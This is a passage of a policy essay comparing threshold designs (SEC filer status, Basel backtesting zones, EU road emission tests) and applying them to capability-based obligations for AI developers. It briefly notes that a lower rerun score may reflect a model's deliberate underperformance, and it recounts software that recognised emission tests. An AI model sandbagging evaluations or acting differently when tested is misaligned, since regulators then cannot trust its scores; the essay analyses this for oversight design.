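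The SEC has since proposed to replace this arrangement with a single $2 billion threshold and a waiting period. Under its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a company would enter or leave the top class only after two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold. The calculation would also use the average share price over ten trading days instead of the price on one day, which reduces random error in the measurement itself. BDO's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations* describes these changes as a way to limit the effect of short-term price swings and give companies more time to prepare. The SEC also wanted to spare companies from checking several overlapping entry and exit limits each year. Still, it asked the public whether to keep a separate, lower exit limit, so it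 evidently regards a lower exit limit and a waiting period as substitutes.

### Which AI measurements can fall

These laws concern quantities that can decline, such as a company's customer count or a platform's user count. But a fixed AI model's abilities do not fade, because its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Better elicitation can only reveal more of those abilities.

If the same model scores lower on a rerun, the cause is probably chance, weaker elicitation or deliberate underperformance, none of which means the model has become safer. For example, if a model scores 57% with good tools and 43% with a simpler setup, the second score is below the exit boundary, but it shows only that the simpler setup elicited less of the model's capability. An exit rule should therefore require elicitation at least as strong as in the test that triggered the obligations.

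A better method than using the highest single score ever recorded is to pool the results within each elicitation setup and use the highest pooled score. This keeps low scores from a weak setup from masking high scores from a strong one. Using the highest single score would lead to repeated false alarms from random error. In ten tests, a model with a true rate of 48% has about a 98% chance of scoring 50% or more at least once.

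A developer has a better reason to ask for release from its obligations when it makes a new version of a model. The new version has different weights and may really be less capable, for example because the developer left dangerous material out of its training. But the old weights still exist, so a duty to guard them against theft should continue until the developer deletes them. The regulator must also decide whether a new version inherits the status of the old one. If every version starts afresh, hysteresis has no effect, and a developer could shed its obligations by making a trivial update. If every version inherits the status, a small, harmless model may carry obligations because of a larger model in the same family. This question mostly does not arise under the European and American rules, because a company or platform keeps its legal identity from year to year.

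A corrected test is another good reason. If the model had memorised the answers, or a scoring fault gave it credit for failed tasks, the earlier score was too high, and the regulator should recalculate the developer's status as if the error had never happened. It should not require a score below the exit boundary, because the gap between the boundaries is meant to absorb random error, not known mistakes. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports a similar argument by Stripchat's operator, which told the court that new user data showed the platform should never have received very large status. EU Law Analysis (2026) listed the case as still pending in February 2026, although the designation had already ended.

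Stronger safeguards justify lifting only some obligations. They reduce the danger from a model but not its capabilities, so it remains above the capability threshold. A regulator could reasonably stop delaying the model's release once the safeguards work, but it should not lift the duty to maintain them, because the risk stays lower only while they are in place.

Finally, the regulator may revise the threshold. If software companies have fixed the kinds of flaw that a model can exploit, the same ability may do less harm. The score that justifies obligations is then higher, even though the model's own score has not changed.

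Some proposals tie duties to a quantity that can fall even when no model becomes less capable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from bank regulation, would tighten requirements when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax them in calmer periods. Its index combines the recent rate of progress at leading developers, results from dangerous-capability tests, and how fast scores on standard tasks are changing. A rate of progress is a sensible basis for deciding how often to test or how much to hold in reserve, but a poor one for deciding whether to guard an existing model, which is just as dangerous after progress slows.

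### Same score, different obligations

The most obvious objection to hysteresis is that it treats like cases differently, since two models with the same score today may be subject to different obligations. The Digital Services Act can likewise treat two platforms with 44 million users each differently if only one was recently above 45 million.

European law judges such complaints by a general principle, restated in the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), that a law must not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. Where legislators have broad discretion, a court will find a breach only if the distinction is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate to the law's aim. Amazon had argued that the 45 million threshold unfairly spared smaller marketplaces. The court disagreed, because a marketplace of that size can expose a significant part of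 the Union to illegal content. SpaceDaily reported that Amazon said it intended to appeal. The judgment did not decide whether a law may treat two services of equal size differently because of their past, but it suggests that a defender of hysteresis would have to show that past status is relevant to the rule's purpose.

Past scores are often relevant evidence, even when two models have the same latest score. Suppose one model scored 57% and then 50%, while another scored 46% and then 50%. If every true rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the first model has about a 92% chance of being above the cutoff, and the second has about a 21% chance.

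This reply does not cover every case. A model that scored 57% and then 47% has the same average, 52%, as one that scored 54% and then 50%. The evidence about the two models is equally strong, but only the first model's developer has obligations, because only that model crossed the entry boundary.

The remaining justification is stability. A developer cannot sensibly hire security staff, build safeguards and make promises to customers for one quarter at a time. Intermittent protection is also of little use to the public, since nobody can undo a theft that happened during a gap. The SEC gives a similar reason for its proposed waiting period, which is meant to give companies and investors some consistency and predictability. A rule based only on the latest score cannot provide this stability, because it must change a developer's status whenever the score crosses the line.

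The argument for stability is weaker when it protects developers that have no obligations. A model that keeps scoring 54% never reaches an entry boundary of 56%, although it is very probably above the cutoff. If the danger is severe, predictability for the developer is a poor reason to leave the model without obligations. For such dangers, the precautionary version is easier to defend, because it sets the entry boundary at or below the cutoff and lifts obligations only at a still lower score. Where two developers hold exact copies of a model, a regulator can avoid treating them differently by pooling their results and giving both the same status.

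### Obligations that outlive their reason

If a fixed model's abilities never decline, a developer may never qualify for exit on the basis of test scores. Its obligations could then continue long after they had stopped doing much good, for instance because other models with the same ability were freely available. A false alarm can also last a long time. With boundaries at 56% and 44%, a model with a true rate of 48% that triggers the obligations by chance keeps them for about seven more tests on average, or for hundreds under the precautionary version.

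A fixed threshold can also become outdated. When the SEC created its top class in 2005, companies above the $700 million threshold made up nearly 95% of the value of the American stock market. The SEC estimated in 2026 that a $2 billion threshold would cover 93.5% of the value held by outside investors. The two measures differ, but they suggest that as share prices rose, a threshold meant for the largest companies came to include many smaller ones.

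Legislators usually keep thresholds up to date by scheduling reviews. The Accounting Directive requires the Commission to review its monetary limits for inflation at least every five years. Linklaters' *EU Commission amends Accounting Directive to adjust the size criteria* reports that the Commission raised them by 25% in 2023, after the high inflation of 2021 and 2022. The Digital Services Act adds a formula, under which the Commission must reset the user threshold to 10% of the Union's population if that population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The Commission also had to evaluate the threshold by November 2025, when it judged 45 million users to be adequate. A broader evaluation of the Act is due by November 2027.

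The EU's AI Act is less definite about updating its compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Article 51(3) provides for updates but contains no automatic formula, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. It would be hard to write a simple formula for a capability threshold, because no published statistic tracks an ability's danger the way population figures track a platform's reach. People would have to judge each case, and five years would be too long to wait when models change within months.

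Regulators need to review individual models as well as the threshold, because it may be right to lift the obligations on a particular model even if the threshold is still correct. A strong result from a fixed AI model is as informative after a year as on the day of the test, so it should not expire as failures do in bank supervision, where supervisors count a risk model's failures over a rolling year. A regulator could set a date for reconsidering each developer's obligations and specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear. If the obligations lapse unless the regulator renews them, the regulator bears the burden of proof, and a staff shortage could free a dangerous model from them. If they continue unless the developer shows good grounds for lifting them, the burden falls on the developer, which knows more about its model and can pay for the tests. Continuing the obligations by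 default is safer for severe dangers, but the regulator then needs a deadline for its answer, or a developer with a good case could wait indefinitely.

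## The three zones for testing banks' risk models

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have used green, yellow and red zones to judge the statistical models banks use to estimate their trading risk. The zones come from the *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors whose standards national authorities write into their own rules. The Committee published the error rates that led it to reject a single cutoff, and researchers have since compared banks' risk estimates with their actual losses.

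### Value-at-risk, backtests and exceptions

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital to absorb losses before depositors and other creditors suffer them. The capital required for trading depends on value-at-risk, an estimate of the most the bank is likely to lose over a given period at a given confidence level. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100.

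A bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its one-day value-at-risk. As Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, banks typically multiply the one-day figure by √10 to cover a ten-day period. Under the 1996 rule, they then normally hold capital equal to three times the average ten-day figure over the last 60 days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk stays at $10 million, it needs about $95 million in capital. But the bank calculates value-at-risk with its own model, so it can hold less capital by understating its risk.

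Backtesting guards against this temptation. Each day, the bank compares its trading result with the value-at-risk it forecast for that day. A loss larger than the forecast is an exception. Every quarter, the bank and its supervisor count the exceptions over the last 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate risk model has 99% coverage, meaning losses stay within the forecast on 99% of days, so it averages 2.5 exceptions a year.

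The forecast assumes that the bank keeps the positions it held at the end of the previous day, but its actual result also includes fees and the effects of trades made during the day. The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with their actual profits and losses and once with the result they would have had if their positions had not changed.

### Why a single threshold was not enough

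If trading results follow a bell curve, a risk estimate with 99% coverage is nearly 25% larger than one with 97% coverage, so a model with 97% coverage leaves the bank with much less capital. Supervisors want to tell the two models apart, but 250 days of data are too few to do it reliably. The table gives the chance that a risk model lands in each zone, calculated from the Committee's figures.

| True coverage | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
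|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors had rejected every risk model with five or more exceptions, they would have rejected 10.8% of accurate models (false alarms). They would also have accepted 12.8% of models with 97% coverage and 43.9% of those with 98% (misses). A threshold of seven would have cut false alarms to 1.4% but raised misses to 37.5% and 76.4%. A threshold of ten would have nearly eliminated false alarms but accepted 77.9% of models with 97% coverage. No threshold keeps both error rates low, which is the reason the Basel Committee gave for rejecting a single one.

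The Committee set both edges of the yellow zone using the chance that an accurate model produces a given number of exceptions or fewer. Yellow starts at the first number for which that chance is at least 95%. The chance is 89.22% for four exceptions and 95.88% for five, so yellow starts at five. Red starts at ten, where the chance reaches 99.99%. An accurate model reaches the yellow zone 10.8% of the time, about twice the 5% a reader might expect, because the 95% includes the boundary number.

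In the AI example, the yellow zone covers both sides of the cutoff, whereas the banking yellow zone lies entirely above the 2.5 exceptions that an accurate model averages. Regulators therefore presume that a bank's model is accurate if it has four or fewer exceptions, and they take no action on many slightly inaccurate models.

### The capital multiplier and the step at five exceptions

Exceptions in the yellow and red zones raise the number by which the bank must multiply its value-at-risk.

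| Exceptions in 250 days | Addition (1996) | Multiplier (1996) | Increase in required capital | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 3.00 | none | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 13% | 1.70 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 17% | 1.76 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 3.65 | 22% | 1.83 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 25% | 1.88 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 3.85 | 28% | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 33% | 2.00 |

The additions are meant to offset the apparent understatement of risk. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. On a bell curve, the 99% estimate is about 1.14 times the 98% estimate, so the multiplier of 3 has to rise by about 0.40. The same calculation raises the multiplier by 22% for seven exceptions and 33% for ten, in line with the table. The Basel Committee warned that real trading losses may have "fat tails", meaning more extreme losses than a bell curve predicts, in which case larger increases might be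 necessary.

The multiplier still jumps at the start of the yellow zone. The fifth exception raises it by about 13%, while each further exception raises it by only 3–4%. For the bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million, the fifth exception adds about $13 million to required capital. Begley and colleagues estimate that trading-risk requirements at their sample of large banks averaged $1.67 billion in 2008. A 13% increase would add about $220 million.

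Supervisors could remove most of the step by starting the additions earlier. By the same bell-curve calculation, three exceptions would justify an addition of about 0.09 and four an addition of about 0.25. But accurate risk models produce three or more exceptions 45.7% of the time, so almost half of all banks with accurate models would receive a small addition each year through bad luck. An AI regulator would face the same choice between a smoother scale and fewer undeserved penalties when setting the interim duties at the bottom of a yellow zone.

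The graduated scale also separates good risk models from bad ones less well than one might expect. If supervisors applied the additions mechanically, the average addition would be 0.05 for an accurate model and 0.63 for a model with 97% coverage. A single threshold at seven exceptions, with the full addition of 1.00, would produce averages of about 0.01 and 0.63. The graduated scale does give models with 98% coverage a larger average addition (0.32 against 0.24), and it avoids raising a bank's capital requirement by a third because of one more exception. Supervisors need information beyond the number of exceptions to tell good models from bad ones more reliably.

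### How supervisors treat yellow and red results

In the yellow zone, the 1996 rule presumes that the bank's capital requirement will rise, but lets the bank argue against the increase. The bank has to show that its risk model is "fundamentally sound", and the supervisor does not have to prove it faulty. The bank might present tests at other confidence levels, or separate backtests for its trading units, which can trace a problem to one office or product. It should also document and explain every exception.

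The supervisor then weighs the causes, which the Basel Committee sorted into four groups:

- **Basic errors.** The bank may have reported an overseas office's positions wrongly, or its computer may divide by the wrong number. The addition should apply, and the supervisor should make sure that the bank repairs the model.
- **Lack of precision.** The model may treat some instruments too crudely. All models simplify, but the addition should apply if one bank's model has this problem more than others.
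- **Bad luck or unusual markets.** Even an accurate model fails on one day in 100, and no model based on past prices foresees every change in the markets. A higher requirement is less appropriate here.
- **Trading during the day.** The bank may have lost money on positions it took after making the forecast. The model is not necessarily at fault, but the supervisor should still consider the addition.

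The size of each loss matters too, since a loss far above the forecast is more worrying than one just above it.

This inquiry differs from the retest in the AI example because supervisors cannot rerun last year's markets. They look instead for the reasons behind the results they already have, which can uncover a systematic error, such as a missing set of positions. Each quarterly count also replaces about a quarter of the old observations with new ones.

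The presumption against a bank is weakest at the low end of the zone, so a bank with five exceptions may well have a good defence, while one with nine probably does not. Suppose half of all banks have accurate risk models and the other half have models with 97% coverage. A bank with five exceptions then has a 62% chance of having an inaccurate model. The chance is 94% with seven exceptions and 99% with nine.

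Ten or more exceptions should lead almost automatically to a multiplier of 4. The supervisor should also investigate and require the bank to start improving its model at once. The only excuse the rule allows is an abrupt change in markets, when many exceptions may share a single cause. The supervisor may then simply tell the bank to update its model quickly, but the Committee wanted supervisors to accept this excuse only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

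### Changes in the current standard

The zones have changed little. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version in force since 2022, calls the middle zone amber and sets the multipliers between 1.50 and 2.00. The multiplier now applies to a different measure of risk, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, so the lower figures do not mean that banks need half as much capital. The percentage increases are almost the same as in 1996. National rulebooks have copied the scheme closely. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank, contains the same error table, zones and multipliers.

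The rules have become stricter. In the amber zone, the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement, whereas under the 1996 text a bank could avoid it by showing that it was not warranted. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still tells supervisors to encourage a bank to present more information before they act. Banks must now count exceptions for both actual and hypothetical results and use the higher number. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out a figure.

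The current standard also applies tests to individual trading desks, and one of these combines a middle zone with hysteresis. Each day, the bank compares the profit or loss that a desk's risk model produces with the one that results from revaluing the desk's positions in full. If the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80, the desk can be green. Below 0.70 it is red, and it must use a standard formula set by supervisors instead of its own model. Between these values it is amber and pays a capital surcharge. (A second measure, of how closely the two distributions match, has its own limits and can also make a desk amber or red.)

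A red desk may return to its own model only after it reaches the green zone and has kept its backtesting exceptions within the limits for 12 months. Suppose two desks both have a correlation of 0.75 and do well on the second measure. One has slipped from green and may keep its own model, with the surcharge. The other was red last quarter and must stay on the standard formula. The correlation threshold for losing the model is therefore 0.70, and the threshold for regaining it is 0.80, with the amber zone in between.

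The backtest for individual desks, by contrast, has single cutoffs. A desk loses the use of its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% confidence or more than 30 at 97.5% confidence within a year. A desk with an accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5%, so false alarms are very rare. But the test often misses inaccurate models, since a desk with 97% coverage instead of 99% would pass the 12-exception cutoff about 96% of the time.

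### Few exceptions in calm years

In calm markets, banks' risk models have produced far fewer exceptions than accurate models would. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) was the first detailed study of models in actual use. It covered six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The 3,640 daily results in the working-paper version included 16 exceptions, when accurate models would have produced about 36. At four of the banks, average value-at-risk ranged from 1.6 to more than three times the loss it was supposed to estimate.

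Canadian banks were even more cautious. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found only two exceptions at the six largest over 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced 74. They calculated that the banks had overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

The design of the backtest may have encouraged this. It penalises a bank for too many exceptions but never for too few, so a bank unsure of its model has a reason to report a higher figure. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the three most cautious banks had less modelling experience and generally less sophisticated models, which fits this explanation. Manganelli (2001), of the European Central Bank, also listed the supervisors' one-sided penalties as a cause in a comment on their work.

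Some of the caution had causes unrelated to the penalties. Banks included fee income in their daily profits but left it out of their forecasts, which hid some losses. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its daily results, the average exception rate rose to nearly 1%, although the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Some banks also estimated risk separately for currencies, interest rates and other categories and then added up the figures, as if the worst losses in each would all come on the same day. Neither study compares these banks with similar banks outside the Basel rule, so the share of the caution due to the zones is unknown.

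Fee income could also hide a poor risk model. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and trading during the day, a systematic error that could lead supervisors to accept faulty models. The current standard excludes fees and commissions from both sets of results.

### Clusters of exceptions in crises

The few exceptions came close together. Of the 16 that Berkowitz and O'Brien recorded, 14 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

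The same thing happened on a larger scale ten years later. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate risk model would average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected 0.63, even though the models were too cautious before and after the crisis and far too optimistic during it.

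In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large American banks and found exception rates during the crisis of 2.7% to 4% at three of them, and 5% and 10% at the other two. Over a full year, 2.7% is about seven exceptions, which falls in the yellow zone, and 4% is ten, which falls in the red zone. The banks' risk estimates rose over months, although their losses had become larger and more erratic almost at once. In the published version, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) add that the estimates were too cautious again after the crisis.

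These clusters undermine the Committee's error table, which assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. When exceptions cluster, a risk model that is right on average over ten years can be in the green zone for nine of them and far into the red zone for one. The model's zone then depends more on the state of the markets than on the model's quality. Related tasks cause a similar problem in an AI test.

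Some of the exceptions in the crisis may also reflect deliberate understatement of risk. Begley and colleagues found that after a drop of one standard deviation in their equity capital, banks had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%. A bank short of capital saves money immediately by reporting a low figure, and faces a penalty later only if its losses reveal the understatement.

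In the same study, the researchers looked for a change in behaviour at the edge of the yellow zone by grouping banks according to their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with two or three, which could still expect to end the year in the green zone, averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to seven, which could expect to end it in yellow, averaged 2.48. One explanation is that the fifth exception brings the largest penalty, so a bank that expects to incur it anyway has less reason to be careful. Another is that the second group had worse models or faced worse markets. The researchers reply that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at this point, and a difference remained after they allowed for each bank's usual record and for conditions in each quarter. But only 24 of their 445 observations were in the yellow group, so the finding is suggestive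 at best.

### Relief during the pandemic

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, markets fell so sharply that many banks had numerous exceptions at the same time. According to the Federal Reserve note *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, the higher multipliers would have amplified a spike in capital requirements that was already large because value-at-risk itself had risen, if regulators had not intervened. Supervisors feared that banks would respond by trading less when buyers were most needed.

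American supervisors let certain banks keep the multiplier that applied on 31 December 2019, according to regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). European law gave supervisors less freedom to disregard exceptions, so in April the European Central Bank (2020) temporarily lowered a separate multiplier, which it sets by judgement, to offset the rise in the one that depends on exceptions.

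In June the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) allowed supervisors to exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in a bank's model. Supervisors could do this only in exceptional circumstances and in individual cases, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020). The regulation described the backtest as "highly procyclical" in a period of extreme volatility, meaning that it raises capital requirements just as a crisis makes capital scarce.

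The 1996 rule had anticipated such an event, and the relief was probably justified, since losses during a pandemic are poor evidence that a particular bank's model is badly built. But the rule was nearly automatic in theory, and regulators still relaxed it within weeks when it affected many large banks at once. Regulators who want an automatic red zone should decide beforehand who may suspend it, on what evidence and for how long.

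### How far the comparison with AI goes

The error table is the easiest part for an AI regulator to copy. The regulator could publish the chance that a model lands in each zone for a range of true success rates, so that developers and the public know how many false alarms and misses to expect. It could also copy the inquiry into causes. Testers can read the record of each solved task to see whether the model worked out the answer or recited it, and the record of each failed task to see whether a tool had broken. Counting a missing result against the developer would be as sensible as it is for banks.

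A bank gets a new observation from the market every trading day, and it can neither choose that observation nor rehearse for it. AI testers, by contrast, have to write their tasks, which is expensive, and the tasks become less useful once they leak into training data.

A backtest checks the accuracy of a bank's risk forecasts, while a capability test tries to measure the danger itself. A bank can take enormous risks and stay in the green zone if it estimates them correctly and holds the required capital. The correct exception rate for a backtest is known to be 1%, but no similar calculation shows which capability score is dangerous. The zones' limited success in classifying forecasts is therefore little evidence that zones would classify dangerous abilities well.

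A closer parallel would be to test developers' forecasts. Suppose a developer publishes, for each new model, a score that it is 80% confident outside testers will not exceed. If a regulator flagged any developer that was wrong on five or more of ten such forecasts, it would flag an accurate developer only 3% of the time, but it would miss a developer whose forecasts held only half the time in 38% of cases. Ten forecasts would be too few to test a claim of 99% confidence. A regulator could use this method to judge how far to trust a developer's own evaluations, but it would still need a capability threshold.

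Capital is also easier to adjust than most duties on AI developers. If a bank understates its risk by 13%, holding 13% more capital roughly corrects the error. Some duties on developers can be scaled in the same way, such as how many outside testers they must use or what share of a model's use they must monitor. Others are all-or-nothing, such as a duty not to release a model's weights.

Bank backtests and AI tests also differ in timing. A backtest uses losses that have already happened. A risk model with 97% coverage takes about eight months on average to produce its fifth exception, and the bank's capital is meant to absorb the losses in the meantime. An AI regulator cannot wait for a series of harmful incidents before concluding that a model is dangerous, so its test has to come before release, and its interim duties have to protect the public while the result is unclear.

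AI regulators also should not copy the relief of 2020 without thought. When many banks have exceptions in the same week, the likely cause is the market, and it makes sense to excuse them. If many AI models score higher in the same month, the cause may be a faulty test, which would justify correcting the scores. But it may also be better elicitation, through a new tool or prompting method. In that case the models really are more dangerous in the hands of anyone who has the method, and the regulator should not excuse any of them.

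## Conformity factors in European car emissions tests

European car regulators also have to compare noisy measurements with a legal limit, but they don't use a yellow zone. Since 2017 the European Union has tested new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory. For the road test, it multiplies the legal limit by a number called the conformity factor, which allows for the error of portable instruments. At first the factor also gave carmakers time to clean up their diesel engines, and three cities challenged it in court.

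### From the laboratory to the road

Nitrogen oxides are exhaust gases that contribute to asthma and other lung diseases. The Euro 6 standard, which has applied to new car models since September 2014, limits them to 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) for diesel cars and 60 for petrol cars. Carmakers need official approval to sell a new model. Until 2017, approval for emissions depended on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

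Carmakers knew the test sequence in advance and could tune their cars to it. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) describes emission controls that worked less well at temperatures outside a range close to the laboratory's, or once the engine had run for about as long as the test lasts. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of breaking emission rules, and the company admitted using software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. Most diesel cars, including other makers', emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The inquiry found that the European Commission and national authorities had known this since at least 2004–2005.

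The laboratory test therefore had a large systematic error, and repeating it would only have reproduced the wrong figure. In January 2011, well before the scandal, the Commission had set up a working group to develop a road test. In this test, a portable instrument on the exhaust pipe measures the flow of gas and the concentration of nitrogen oxides about once a second, while the car drives in town, in the country and on motorways. A new model must pass both the laboratory test and the road test.

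### One factor for two purposes

The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by the conformity factor. DieselNet, a reference site for engine emissions, lists four factors for nitrogen oxides in *EU*, its guide to the road test.

| Stage | Factor | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Planned for new models from January 2020, but never applied | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
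| New models from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| New models from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) introduced the factors of 2.1 and 1.5. The factor of 2.1 was a temporary exception that a manufacturer could request, intended to let manufacturers adapt gradually. After that, cars would have to comply fully with the limit of 80 mg/km, plus a margin for the extra error of portable instruments. The regulation therefore defined the final factor as "1 + margin", with the margin at 0.5.

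A measurement margin protects a carmaker whose car meets the limit but tests above it because of instrument error. It should shrink as instruments improve. A transitional concession permits cars that actually exceed the limit, and its length should depend on how quickly the industry can redesign them. The factor of 2.1 combined the two. It allowed diesel cars 88 mg/km above the legal limit. The Commission's scientists later attributed about 20 to 35 mg/km of this to the instruments, which implies that roughly 60–80% of the allowance was a concession.

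The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's in-house science service, blurs this distinction by attributing the factor of 2.1 only to statistical uncertainty in the test procedure and equipment.

### The negotiations of October 2015

A committee of national experts had to approve the factors. It voted on 28 October 2015, about a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke. The Commission proposed a temporary factor of 1.6 and a final margin of 0.2. The table shows a selection of the countries' replies from the European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the ‘Technical Committee* (2015).

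| | Temporary factor | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Commission proposal | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France | below 2 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Spain | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Poland | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Czech Republic | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Germany wanted a higher temporary factor than the Commission's but did not name a figure. The Netherlands wanted to go straight to the final factor, while Ireland, Malta, Portugal and Cyprus supported the Commission. Few of the arguments in the minutes concern instrument accuracy. Slovenia and Latvia asked the committee to consider the industry's position, and Romania thought a stricter factor would make very little difference to pollution. Denmark wanted strict factors to restore consumers' confidence and protect the environment.

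The chairman then suggested 2.1 followed by 1.5, but most countries considered this too strict. The Commission responded by proposing 2.1 followed by a factor of 1.0 and a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, which it would review every year. The limits in mg/km were the same as in the version that had just failed. The Commission also offered a confidentiality clause for carmakers' emission-control strategies, restored a provision for adjusting the limit to the characteristics of each trip, and moved the final step from September 2019 to January 2020. The committee accepted. Only the Netherlands opposed the deal, according to EU sources quoted by the sustainability news site edie.

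The margin of 0.5 thus began as a bargaining figure, but calling it a measurement tolerance meant that the Commission had to justify it with evidence about instruments. A plain factor of 1.5 could have stayed in place indefinitely without such evidence.

### Estimating the error of the instruments

That same month, the Joint Research Centre had reported that portable instruments might be up to 30% less certain than laboratory equipment, which implies a margin of 0.3. The Commission's proposal of 0.2 was lower, and the final figure of 0.5 was higher. *Real driving emissions* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018), the Centre's 2017 review of the margin, explains the additional 0.2 above 0.3 as an allowance for the worst case and calls 0.5 a conservative estimate for a very broad range of engines.

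The review starts from the way the instrument calculates emissions. It multiplies the concentration of nitrogen oxides by the exhaust flow, adds up the results for the whole trip and divides by the distance. Errors in concentration, flow and distance therefore all affect the answer. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 10% for flow, 5.1% for concentration and 4% for distance, the result is

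√(10² + 5.1² + 4²) ≈ 11.9%

The researchers added 3% for the difficulty of matching the flow and concentration signals in time, bringing the total to about 15%, or 12 mg/km at the diesel limit.

The largest uncertainty came from zero drift, a gradual or sudden change in what the instrument reads when no nitrogen oxides are present. The rules allow a drift of up to 5 parts per million over a trip. Testers can measure the drift at the end, but they cannot tell when it happened. If it builds up steadily, it adds up to 10 mg/km to the result. If it happens at the start, it can add 25 mg/km in the worst case, with a large engine or city driving. The researchers added the drift in full to the other errors, then subtracted 2.5 mg/km for the error already present in laboratory equipment. The total was 19.5 mg/km for steady drift and 34.5 mg/km for immediate drift, which gives the margins of 0.24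 and 0.43.

Their data came from 14 laboratories and from road tests collected by national authorities. In 384 checks, only 2.1% of instruments drifted more than permitted, and the average drift was close to zero. This suggests that drift is mostly random error, so adding it in full was cautious. Giechaskiel and colleagues proposed that future reviews might combine drift with the other errors in the usual way. For steady drift, that would reduce the margin from 0.24 to about 0.17.

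The margin does not cover differences between trips, such as traffic or driving style, so the same car may still pass on one trip and fail on another. It also suits some cars better than others, because drift adds a fixed number of milligrams, which is a larger share of the petrol limit of 60 mg/km than of the diesel limit. The same calculation gives petrol cars a margin of 0.27 to 0.52.

In 2018 the Commission adopted 0.43, the top of the range for diesel cars. DieselNet reports that the Joint Research Centre's later assessments lowered the estimate to 0.32 in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021.

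### The arguments for and against the factor

The Commission defended the deal by comparing it with cars' actual emissions. edie reported that Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner responsible, called it a "significant reduction" in the gap between laboratory and road. In the Commission's announcement, reproduced by the car suppliers' association CLEPA as *European Commission on RDE agreement*, she adds that no other region required such tests. Wired-Gov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* quotes another reason for the factor, that carmakers could do only so much in the short term to improve diesel cars already in production.

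DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) argues that an emissions limit means little without its test procedure, because emissions depend heavily on how a car is driven. On this view, 168 mg/km on the road was a much harder target than 80 mg/km in the old laboratory test.

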